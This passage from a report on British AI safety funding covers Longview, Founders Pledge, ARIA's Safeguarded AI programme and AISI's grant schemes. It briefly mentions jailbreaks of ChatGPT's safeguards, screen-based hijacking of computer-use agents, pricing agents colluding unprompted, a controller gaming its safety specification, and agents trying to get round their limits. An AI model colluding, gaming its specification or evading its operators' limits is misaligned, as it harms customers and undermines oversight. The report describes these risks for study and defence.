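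2. **Checking the science.** Longview consulted two independent experts, whom Townsend thought among the best qualified for the job. It also discussed the case with the previous funder, which had technical expertise of its own.
3. **Checking the people.** The file included references for those who would do the work, and they were very positive.
4. **Asking what the money would change.** Longview considered what would happen if it gave nothing and argued that its support would be especially valuable.
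5. **Setting the terms.** It made part of the funding depend on performance in the first year and planned how to follow up.

Townsend followed the argument and found no serious gap in it, but he had no direct experience of the technical field and had to take most of the key premises on trust from Longview and its advisers. His evaluation is therefore good evidence that Longview asks sensible questions, but much weaker evidence that its conclusions are correct.

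Townsend could judge the results of an older grant better, because he knew the organisation that received it. Longview had predicted what the organisation would achieve in the following years, but did not fully check those predictions in its two follow-up papers. Townsend checked them against public information and found that the organisation had done at least as well as Longview expected.

Longview documented other grants less thoroughly. For at least one, it had barely discussed how large the grant should be. Predictions were optional, and by late 2023 Longview was checking them only when it considered renewing a grant. This is a weakness because grantmakers have most to learn from projects that go badly, and those are less likely to come up for renewal.

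The public reports included much less of this reasoning. Longview's internal papers almost always discussed a grant's possible downsides, but the fund's reports left them out. Townsend put much of the blame on his own organisation, which had written the reports.

Longview Philanthropy published its reasons for the Emerging Challenges Fund's largest set of grants, $733,000 for six European civil society organisations in 2024. The EU had invited the organisations to help draft the code of practice that guides companies on complying with its AI Act. Longview argued that the work was important and easy for donors to understand, that the groups needed money quickly, and that having several funders would keep them credibly independent of any one interest.

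Some grants begin before any organisation has a plan. Founders Pledge's largest grant in 2025, $400,000 for work on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, grew out of research by the fund's co-lead, Christian Ruhl. He and the charity developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis, the expert who would carry it out. Longview Philanthropy also uses open calls. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) invited bids to study how AI could help a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. Longview expected typical grants of between $100,000 and $2 million a year.

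### Few of the published AI grants went to Britain

The table lists AI grants from the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023 and 2024 and from Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund in 2025. Some recipients also work on other technologies.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Longview, 2023** | | |
| Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) | $220,000 | Automated tests of AI models |
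| Harvard University | $110,000 | Study of language models' beliefs and safeguards |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 | Finding weaknesses in AI systems with superhuman skill |
| **Longview, 2024** | | |
| Six European civil society groups | $733,000 | Work on the EU's AI code of practice |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on AI and biosecurity policy |
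| **Founders Pledge, 2025** | | |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI between experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | American government capacity on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning US–China talks on very advanced AI |
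| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control specialists about AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings on US–China AI talks |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, is the only one of these recipients that is clearly British. Its $150,000 is about 6% of the $2.45 million in the table. Founders Pledge also gave about $40,000 in 2025 to Inter Mediate, a London charity that arranges confidential diplomacy, but that grant was for talks on nuclear weapons.

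The 6% share for British groups may not reflect Longview's AI giving as a whole, because the table covers only a small part of it. The 18 organisations in the Frontier AI Fund's first report are known only to people who have seen the report, and some may well be British. But the published grants are no evidence that an adviser with a London office favours British projects. Both advisers look for the best projects anywhere, and for policy on the most advanced AI these are often in Washington, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

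Little of the money in the table paid for technical research. The three grants from 2023 account for $430,000, less than a fifth of the total. Most of the rest was for policy, diplomacy or training. A British university team working on alignment would have found little among these grants to replace a research council grant, though the private funds may be different.

### Which other private funds are British?

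British researchers can apply to several other private funds, most of them American. Townsend's list of alternatives to Longview includes Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, all based in the US. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, however, has distributed much of the money given by Tallinn, who is Estonian.

The Long-Term Future Fund is harder to assign to one country, because it belonged to Effective Ventures, which had both a British and an American charity, and it has paid for work in many countries. Compared with Longview, it put more of its money into AI, made smaller grants and was more willing to support individuals and new projects. A researcher in London or Oxford without a university post therefore had a better chance of funding from it than from Longview, whose public fund usually supported larger organisations.

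Giving What We Can runs a pooled fund called the Risks and Resilience Fund. In November 2023 it planned to split the fund's money equally between Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Longview says it has not examined the Risks and Resilience Fund in depth, but now suggests it to donors who used to give to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Few private funders of AI safety have British donors, British control and mainly British recipients. The Leverhulme Trust meets these criteria through its funding of its Cambridge centre, although much of that centre's work concerns the wider effects of AI on society. Some international donors now fund British teams through AISI's Alignment Project, a government scheme.

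### Do the advisers add independent judgement?

Longview describes itself as independent and says that donors who believe in its mission pay for its operations. If this is true, an AI safety group turned down by Open Philanthropy can get a second opinion from Longview, but otherwise it may be applying to the same people again.

There are good reasons for doubt. Open Philanthropy helps pay for Longview's operations and has given it nearly $20 million in general support. An adviser that depends on one funder for a large part of its budget may be slow to disagree with it, even if the funder gives no orders. Longview's staff also come from a small professional world. Aidan O'Gara, one of its two AI grantmakers in April 2025, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Epoch and the Center for AI Safety, all of which had received Open Philanthropy grants. People trained in the same few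 organisations may share blind spots, although those organisations are also where one would look for expertise.

The funders also support some of the same projects. FAR.AI and the Horizon Institute, both in the table above, have received Open Philanthropy money too. Townsend found that many Emerging Challenges Fund grants went to projects that somebody else would otherwise have paid for. He thought the fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to displace money from Open Philanthropy or Longview's major donors. In one case, Longview and another funder decided together how much each would give.

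The two advisers' funding also overlaps. Both have funded the Carnegie Endowment and Pacific Forum, an American institute that arranges talks on security. In 2025 they and two other funders set up a joint nuclear fund, which gave $5.4 million to 12 projects chosen from nearly 500 applications. Pooling money is a sensible way to pay for large projects, but applicants get one decision where they might have had several.

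Even Townsend's evaluation came from inside this network. Giving What We Can had started the fund he was evaluating and asked Longview to run it, and both organisations belonged to Effective Ventures. Two people from Founders Pledge commented on his draft. He disclosed all this, and Giving What We Can stopped handling the fund's communications during the evaluation to reduce the conflict. The team also had only about one working week of two researchers' time for each organisation, so its report can't establish whether Longview's judgement is independent.

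Longview replies that it aims to fund what larger donors leave out. When it opened its AI service to more donors in 2025, it said it would recommend projects that the largest funders were unlikely to pay for in full, that could accept money only from certain kinds of donor, or that would benefit from having more donors. It claimed that a donation filling one of these gaps could be several times more valuable than a further donation from an existing funder. Townsend adds that replacing another funder's money isn't always a waste, because that funder can spend the savings elsewhere and Longview may be better placed to support the project.

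Some of Longview's choices suggest independent judgment. It says that in 2025 it helped to start work on digital sentience and on "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which build safeguards into the chips that run AI. The digital sentience fund is not an obvious choice even to people who share Longview's general outlook. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the digital sentience fund, whose manager defended it.

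The collapse of FTX showed why more donors would help. If Longview brings in people who would not otherwise have given to AI safety, grantees depend less on any one donor, even if Longview and Open Philanthropy agree about every project. Longview therefore has a stronger case that it adds donors than that it adds useful judgement of its own. To test its judgement, outsiders would need to know which projects it supported after a larger funder had turned them down. They can't find this out because Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors.

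## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme as first designed, 2024 to autumn 2025

ARIA put £59 million into one idea, while Longview and Founders Pledge spread their donors' money across many projects. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that very capable AI could help run systems such as power grids and clinical trials, with a mathematical limit on its chance of causing serious harm. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

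The idea came from David Dalrymple, an ARIA programme director. The Next Web (2024) reported that he had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and done extensive research on AI safety. ARIA published his plan, which it calls a programme thesis, in February 2024 and opened the first call for proposals in April. By April 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern machine learning, was the programme's scientific director.

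### Why Dalrymple wanted proofs as well as tests

AI companies usually check a new model in two ways. They ask it many questions to estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and they pay skilled people to try to make it misbehave. Both methods test only a sample of the model's behaviour. Users will ask questions that nobody tested and build the model into larger programs that its developers never saw.

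*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

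The comparison is only partly fair, because engineers understand steel much better than anyone understands a large neural network. Dalrymple planned to avoid having to understand the network by using a powerful AI to produce a smaller system for one job, and then proving something about the smaller system.

### What a guarantee consists of

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a version of what Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that each use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

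A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions would affect the world. For a power grid, it would cover the generators, lines, weather and demand, but could leave out most other things. It has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know from experience that a certain line fails one day in a thousand, so the model can include that probability. Nobody can give a reliable probability for some other events, such as a new kind of cyberattack. The model can list those possibilities without probabilities, and the guarantee then has to hold for every one of them.

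A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. ARIA's thesis gives an example in which the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Applying this rule to a grid requires the world model to predict what would happen with and without the AI controller.

The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. At best it provides a proof, but it may instead provide an upper limit on the chance of failure, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

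A proof certificate is evidence that lets a simple program confirm a result. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 is correct, so that pair serves as a certificate. People could likewise let an AI they don't trust search for a safety proof, because they would need to trust only the program that checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for this program.

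### How the gatekeeper would work

ARIA calls the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper", because an AI system could act in a critical setting only after passing its checks. The thesis describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Experts build the world model with the help of AI assistants of about human ability, and people review every change.
2. The people affected by the system discuss which risks they would accept, and the team turns their answers into a specification.
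3. A more powerful AI, kept in a secure environment, trains a controller for the task and looks for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. The checker examines the proof. If it finds a fault, the training continues.
5. Once a controller passes, people decide whether to use it.

Only the controller runs the grid, never the powerful AI, and the controller can do nothing else. This makes the method a poor fit for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may ask for anything.

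A single proof for the whole controller may be too hard to find, so the thesis also allows checks during operation. Before each action, the verifier would have to show that a backup controller could bring the grid back to safety afterwards. If the check failed or took too long, the backup would take over. The backup could be slow and wasteful as long as it was safe. Other software would compare incoming data with the world model and warn the operators if they no longer matched.

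Dalrymple's much larger ambition was for countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees like these. In the thesis's simplified model of their choices, they might agree if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. That would require competitors to be very patient, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about how they behave.

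### A worked example: a power grid

The following numbers are invented, but they show how one kind of proof works. Suppose an AI controller adjusts the output of power stations every five minutes, and "unsafe" means a state in which the grid is about to black out. The AI proposes a formula that gives every possible state of the grid a danger score, and the verifier confirms four facts about it:

- The score is never negative.
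- It starts at 0.001.
- It never rises on average. Whatever state the grid is in, the expected score after the controller's next action is no higher than the score now.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.

These facts show that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1%. Suppose the grid is run 100,000 times in the world model, and the score is frozen whenever a run becomes unsafe. The score cannot rise on average, so the expected total over all the runs is at most 100,000 × 0.001, or 100. Each unsafe run adds at least 1 to that total and no run can subtract from it, so the expected number of unsafe runs is at most 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. This limit holds however long each run lasts.

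ARIA's thesis lists certificates based on supermartingales (scores that never rise on average) among the kinds of proof that the programme might use.

The same rule can be used to check individual actions. Suppose the score is now 0.001 and the controller is considering two options.

| Proposed action | Possible next scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a reserve generator now | 0.0005 (90% chance) or 0.005 (10%) | 0.00095 | Allowed |
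| Wait another five minutes | 0.0005 (80% chance) or 0.005 (20%) | 0.0014 | Blocked |

Starting the generator could still turn out badly. If the score rose to 0.005, the chance of a blackout from that point would be at most 0.5%. The original limit of 0.1% already accounts for this possibility.

Finding the formula is the hard part. A real grid has thousands of changing quantities, and the verifier must show that the rule holds for every state in the model.

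The 0.1% limit holds only if the world model is right. Suppose the model treats two power lines as independent, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The calculated chance of losing both on the same day would be one in a million. But if the lines run through the same valley, a storm that brings down one will probably bring down the other, and the true chance could be close to one in 1,000. The proof would be mathematically valid and the checker would accept it, but the real grid would be less safe than the proof implied.

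Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such mistakes. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one action every five minutes and an ε of one in 100,000, the model has at least a 99.7% chance of being right for a whole day. Error in the model could therefore add almost 0.3% to the day's risk, roughly three times the 0.1% from the proof. Over a year, the minimum chance that the model is right falls to about 35%.

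### How ARIA divided the £59 million

ARIA split the programme into three Technical Areas (TAs), each meant to address a different doubt. Scaffolding (TA1) was meant to address the doubt that anyone can write down what safety means in the real world. It would produce a language for world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs. Machine Learning (TA2) was meant to address the doubt that AI with guarantees could ever compete with ordinary AI, and Applications (TA3) the doubt that anyone would use AI with guarantees even if it worked.

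ARIA began with the theory behind Scaffolding because most of the plan depended on it. ARIA had meant to leave Applications until last, but moved it forward after outsiders warned that the tools might not suit any real customer.

The table gives the sums that ARIA announced or estimated in its calls for proposals, with the planned dates. ARIA (2024) set the budget for the work on society and law, and *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect, gives the combined budget for the software and its interface.

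| Part of the programme | Sum announced or estimated | Teams planned | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: Theory (TA1.1) | Up to £3.5 million, then about £1.9 million | 10 to 16 at first | To September 2025, then to September 2026 |
| Scaffolding: Backend (TA1.2) and Human-Computer Interface (TA1.3) | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 | 27 and 30 months, with a decision after 12 on whether to continue |
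| Scaffolding: Sociotechnical Integration (TA1.4) | £3.4 million, then £1 million | 2 to 6 at first | 18 months from March 2025 for the first phase |
| Machine Learning (TA2) | £1 million, then £18 million | Up to 5, then 1 | 3.5 months in 2025, then 2026 and 2027 |
| Applications (TA3) | £5.4 million, then £8.2 million or £8.4 million | About 10, then 2 to 4 | To March 2026, then to the end of 2027 |

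ARIA gives both figures for the second phase of Applications in the same document. With either figure, the calls add up to about £57 million of the £59 million. Scaffolding would have received about £24 million, Machine Learning £19 million and Applications almost £14 million.

The timetable was tight. The theory teams were due to finish defining the new language in September 2026, and the software teams had until August or September 2027 to turn it into working tools. The Applications teams had to deliver products or real trials by the end of 2027, three or four months later. They could use prototypes in the meantime, but a long delay to the theory would have affected all the other teams. The Machine Learning organisation would also have started work in early 2026, more than eight months before the final definition of the language its AI was supposed to use.

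### The theory projects

ARIA expected to fund between 10 and 16 theory projects, but it lists 22. If they shared the full £3.5 million equally, each received about £159,000 for the first phase.

The ARIA list reflects wider eligibility rules than those of the research councils. Researchers at British universities lead 13 of the projects, and researchers at universities in Italy and Estonia lead three. Of the other six leaders, four work at companies, non-profit groups and small research organisations, and two are independent researchers, who could not have led a bid for UKRI's 2023 responsible AI award.

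Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham is closest to the power grid example. It concerns supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. An engineer could use temporal logic to state that the grid must never black out, or that power must return within an hour of a fault. The second is harder to prove because the proof must show that something good will happen as well as rule out something bad.

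Amar Hadzihasanovic leads work at Tallinn University of Technology on Petri nets, diagrams that show how items or signals move through a system. They suit processes in which several things happen at once, such as goods passing through a warehouse. Pawel Sobocinski leads a separate project at Tallinn that uses diagrams to express reasoning about probability.

Several teams are trying to connect different kinds of model. David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. In an example from the thesis, a health model and a grid model may need to exchange results because a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Fernando Rosas at Sussex works on "multi-scale" world models, which could link a detailed description of a system to a simpler one.

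Stefano Gogioso's project at the company Hashberg is about the calculations needed to verify neural networks. Alessandro Abate at Oxford leads a project on certifying AI agents that act in the world. He also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple.

Six of the 22 project titles contain the word "safe", "safety" or "safeguarded", including "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Vanessa Kosoy at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. Most of the other titles could belong to grants in pure mathematics or computer science. ARIA chose theory that the programme's later tools would need, so the projects' link to safer AI depended on the rest of the programme succeeding.

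ARIA wanted all this work to lead to one document, about as long as a dissertation and with one lead author, that would define the new language. There was a risk that the 22 teams, which had different mathematical habits, would not agree on a single language. ARIA planned to survey the teams confidentially twice a year about how well they worked together, and to consider whether they were using one another's results.

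### Who decides what is safe, and who would use the system

According to ARIA, six teams in Sociotechnical Integration (TA1.4) worked on questions that mathematicians cannot settle alone. Cullen O'Keefe at the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI that follows the law. Markus Brill at Warwick studies how to combine people's different safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. For example, residents near a power station may accept fewer risks than customers who want cheap electricity, and somebody has to decide which limit goes into the specification.

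Applications (TA3) was for teams with a practical problem. At the University of Exeter, for example, SAINTES is developing AI to support decisions about energy systems, according to Longterm Wiki. ARIA asked product developers like this to spend the first phase learning what customers needed, finding data and writing a series of increasingly hard test problems. An energy team might begin with three generators and work up to a region, but the first phase was not meant to put an AI in charge of a real grid.

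ARIA also invited organisations that might buy such a system to apply for funding. They could explain how they worked and what evidence they would need, without hiring their own research team.

### The planned £18 million award

The largest award in the plan was £18 million for one organisation to do all the main Machine Learning (TA2) work. The organisation would have adapted existing AI models to help write world models, reason about them, check whether plans were safe and train controllers. ARIA later cancelled this part of the programme.

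A company or university could not receive ARIA's money directly, but it could create a separate non-profit in the UK with its own board. New teams could also apply. ARIA worried that the technology would be easy to misuse, because a tool that can train an AI to meet any specification can also train it to meet a harmful one. The funded organisation therefore needed first-rate security and a board whose only mission was to make sure that its decisions about the technology served humanity.

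The application form reflected this concern, allowing up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation but only 10 for the technical plan. Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if the application succeeded.

ARIA set aside £1 million to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared bids, though others could also apply. The deadline was 1 October 2025. ARIA planned to announce its choice by the end of the year but reserved the right to choose nobody.

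Giving the whole job to one organisation made it easier to keep dangerous work secure and to join the parts, but left the programme without a substitute if that organisation failed. The winner would have had to hire excellent machine learning researchers on a budget of about £11 million a year, including the outside money, while AI companies competed for the same people. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis listed as an open question whether the programme could attract strong enough people to the UK.

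### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection to their approach, that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough to support a useful guarantee. Small changes can have large effects, and people are especially hard to predict.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If engineers do not know how customers will behave, the model can allow for a range of behaviour and the verifier can check all of it. This makes the guarantee more accurate, but it may also make it useless. A grid model that allows every household to switch on every appliance at once would leave the controller with almost no plan it could prove safe.

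Another reply is that a dangerous AI would also need an accurate model of the world. If it could carry out a complicated plan to take control, the world must be predictable enough to model. This only partly answers the objection, because an attacker needs just one plan that works, while a safety model must cover every serious way that things could go wrong. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both highly accurate and easy to understand.

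Their third and strongest reply is that every method of making AI safe, including ordinary testing, depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts those assumptions where people can examine them. A reviewer could find the mistake about the two power lines by reading the model, but might never find it in a list of test results. This is a better reason to write world models than to trust the final percentage, which can look much more certain than the assumptions behind it.

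ARIA made the task easier by looking for applications where scientists already understood the basics, good measurements were available and small errors at the start would not ruin the predictions. A power grid fits these criteria far better than an AI that advises millions of people or manages a company. Success with a grid would have been valuable, but it would not have shown that the method could control the most general systems.

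### Can anyone write down what "safe" means?

A perfect world model would still need a good specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would not solve the problem, because nobody has a reliable way to read a large model's beliefs.

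A simpler measure can make things worse. A power grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, so an engineer might define safety as keeping the frequency steady. A controller could then meet the specification by cutting off a hospital. The engineer could add a rule about hospitals, but a capable AI might find another gap. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a good measure often stops being reliable once it becomes the target.

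In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already write formal specifications for robots, drones and medical devices. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. For example, a car maker can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what makes an image show one. Some useful specifications are narrower, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser be provably unable to make certain pathogens.

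For more general systems, they hope AI will help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two versions disagree. They also argue that most other approaches have the same problem, because developers must define what they are training an AI to do. This is true, but developers who train an AI on people's ratings do not usually claim to have proved it safe. A formal guarantee is a stronger claim, so a gap in the specification matters more.

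Such gaps are easier to find for a grid controller than for a general-purpose AI, because engineers have decades of blackouts to learn from.

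## The AI Security Institute's first grant schemes, 2024 to 2025

The government set up AISI in 2023 to test models that companies had already built, whereas ARIA was looking for ways to prove that an AI controller was safe. In May 2024 AISI announced grants for outsiders to study what happens when hospitals, banks and courts start using AI models. In March 2025 it opened a second scheme that also covered research on the models themselves.

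The government announced £8.5 million for the first scheme and £5 million for the second. AISI appears to have made public only 20 grants, all from the first scheme and worth at most £4 million in total.

### Why a testing body began to pay outsiders

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants on 22 May 2024 at an international AI summit in Seoul. AISI had published its first test results earlier that week. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Donelan argued that AISI now had a system for testing models, so the next job was to make AI safe across society.

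The harm a model does depends partly on where people use it. AISI's testers could find out whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but testing the model would not show whether a hospital's computers could survive one. Systemic research would involve finding the hospital's weak points and trying to fix them, perhaps with AI. The government gave the example of fake images, and wanted ideas for stopping them on the platforms where they spread instead of in the models that produce them.

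This work needed people who understood hospitals, banks or schools as well as AI. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* says the institute wanted to be prepared in case AI research kept advancing rapidly and many more sectors adopted AI within two to five years. One goal of the first phase was to build a wider community of researchers working on the risks. AISI also hoped to find "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated", according to its *Systemic Safety Grants*.

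Shahar Avin led the scheme with Christopher Summerfield, one of AISI's research directors. Avin was on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had helped to found.

### From 300 applications to 20 grants

AISI first called the awards "fast grants", but it took almost five months to open the competition. Applicants could submit proposals from 15 October to 26 November 2024. AISI planned to shortlist by mid-December, decide by mid-January and start the projects on 5 February 2025, 71 days after the deadline. Only shortlisted applicants had to produce a detailed budget, which was due by 9 January.

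The whole scheme was worth £8.5 million. Its first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

UKRI ran the review through EPSRC and Innovate UK. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the 82, and AISI chose 20, fewer than 7% of all applications. AISI did not say how closely it followed the panel's advice.

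The lead organisation had to be in the UK but, unlike in the research councils' 2023 competition for responsible AI, it could be a company, a charity or a public body. Even so, a university is the first organisation named for 17 of the 20 projects. The exceptions are the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newtons Tree and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In May 2024 the government had named the Turing Institute as a partner in delivering the scheme, but by October it was naming only the two UKRI bodies.

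### What the grants paid for

AISI published each project's title but not the size of its grant. Twenty grants at the £200,000 limit would have used the whole £4 million, so either every project got the maximum or AISI awarded less than it had planned.

The Turing Institute's project has produced the clearest public result. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell studied how people use AI to spread false information after terror attacks and other emergencies, and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that they reviewed earlier research, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI played a part, including the Southport murders and the Bondi Beach attack. Their report, published in February 2026,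 urged the government to decide in advance how serious such a threat must be before it steps in. It also urged AI companies to warn users who ask chatbots about an unfolding crisis.

Some of the team's examples show why testing a model on its own would not be enough. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, reported that during the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the chatbot Grok labelled AI-generated videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities as real in replies to users of the social network X. People in those cities were looking for safe zones at the time. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, users ran the FBI's blurry photographs of a suspect through AI tools to sharpen them, and some of the tools changed the man's face.

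The fifteen cases show that the problem is real and occurs in more than one country, but not how much disorder AI caused, because rumours also spread after attacks when AI isn't involved. The researchers understand the threat better than the possible responses. Stockwell suggested putting fact-checking services inside messaging apps, but said more research was needed on which responses work.

At Oxford, Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi received a grant to study agents that operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. They planned to define the dangers, test for them and work on certifying that an agent is safe. *MIP against Agent* (2025) shows how attackers can hijack these agents with doctored patches in images that appear on the screen. It acknowledges Bibi's "UK AISI Fast Grant" along with many other funders. But it came out in March 2025, only weeks after the projects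 were due to start, so much of the work was probably under way before AISI paid for any of it.

AISI announced the aims of the other 18 projects but gave little detail about their methods. Newtons Tree's project is about supervising large language models in clinical care. Shoaib Ehsan at Southampton and his partners in London and Australia are studying AI models that can work out where a photograph was taken, and how to protect people from misuse of these models, such as by stalkers. Each project could receive up to £200,000.

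Three projects study how AI agents behave towards each other. Two are in Edinburgh and London, and the third, on telecoms networks, is in Leeds. If two shops each let an agent set their prices, for example, the agents might learn that both shops do better when neither cuts its prices. Customers would then pay more, even though nobody had told the agents to collude. A tester who examined either agent alone might find nothing wrong.

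In one Oxford project, Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on AI and "hard choices". Chang has long argued that two options, such as two very different careers, can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Most AI systems turn every option into a score, so they can't represent such a choice. AISI described the aim as safer and "more aligned" decisions, so the project hardly fits the systemic label and is closer to alignment than to the protection of hospitals or banks.

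### The second phase

AISI had planned the £200,000 grants as a first step. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute promised a later call for "more substantial proposals", and £4.5 million of the announced money remained for it.

That call does not seem to have happened. The only contrary evidence is a blog post on an AI auditing company's website, *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024). In a September 2025 update to the post, Werner claimed that DSIT had confirmed in July 2025 a second phase of £4 million to £4.5 million and would invite proposals in October. No official announcement appears to support this. By June 2025 AISI was describing the scheme's objectives in the past tense and stating on its grants page that applications had closed.

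So the £8.5 million does not count as money awarded. If AISI did drop the second phase, that also affects the research, because in twelve months researchers can describe a weakness in a hospital or a court, but they can rarely build a remedy and find out whether anyone will use it.

### The Challenge Fund

On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after changing its name, AISI opened the £5 million Challenge Fund. The government called this "fresh funding", so it apparently did not come from money left over from the systemic safety grants.

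The fund offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply, subject to checks on their institutions. Companies could not apply, so Newtons Tree could not have used the fund to continue its systemic project. Applicants had to show that the research would not happen without the grant, a test much like Longview's.

Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are measures that stop people misusing a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. AISI also welcomed other ideas about safe and secure AI.

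AISI ran this competition itself, in two stages. Applicants first sent an expression of interest with a statement that they were eligible. Those who passed then worked on a full application with a Research Sponsor from AISI, as applicants to the Alignment Project did later. This support helps applicants who have never written a government bid, but it also means AISI contributes to the proposals it will judge.

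The original terms would have been hard on a small organisation. According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), each of the two decisions could take 12 weeks, with extra time between them for revisions. The government had promised at launch to name the winners within 12 weeks. AISI also planned to pay only after approving a project's final report, though it would consider earlier part payments. A charity with a £200,000 project might have had to cover a year's salaries from its reserves.

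AISI soon improved its selection timetable and payment terms. By June 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it aimed to complete the whole selection in roughly eight to ten weeks. It would pay monthly in arrears and might make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. A copy of the notice in Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* shows a deadline about a year after publication, so AISI may have brought the date forward. AISI doesn't seem to have given a reason for the closure, but the launch of its much larger Alignment Project in July would have been a good reason to stop taking applications for the smaller fund.

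There appears to be no public list of Challenge Fund awards or count of applicants. The £5 million would have paid for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum, but it is unknown how much of it AISI awarded.

### What each scheme counted as a safety problem

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Sum announced | Up to £8.5 million, including £4 million for the first phase | £5 million |
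| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 over 12 months | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Who could lead | British universities, companies, charities and public bodies | Universities and non-profit organisations in any country |
| Who chose | Reviewers organised by UKRI, then AISI | AISI |
| Main subject | The institutions and infrastructure that use AI | AI models and their misuse, as well as society's resilience |
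| Awards made public | 20 | No list found |

If an electricity company let an AI agent schedule its repairs, researchers on a systemic project might study whether engineers would still know how to schedule them if the agent broke down, or whether the regulator would learn of a near miss. The Challenge Fund could have paid for that work under societal resilience. It could also have paid a team to find out whether an outsider can trick the agent into switching off a substation (safeguards), how to stop the agent switching one off even if it is trying to get round the company's limits (control), or how to train it so that it never tries to get round them (alignment).

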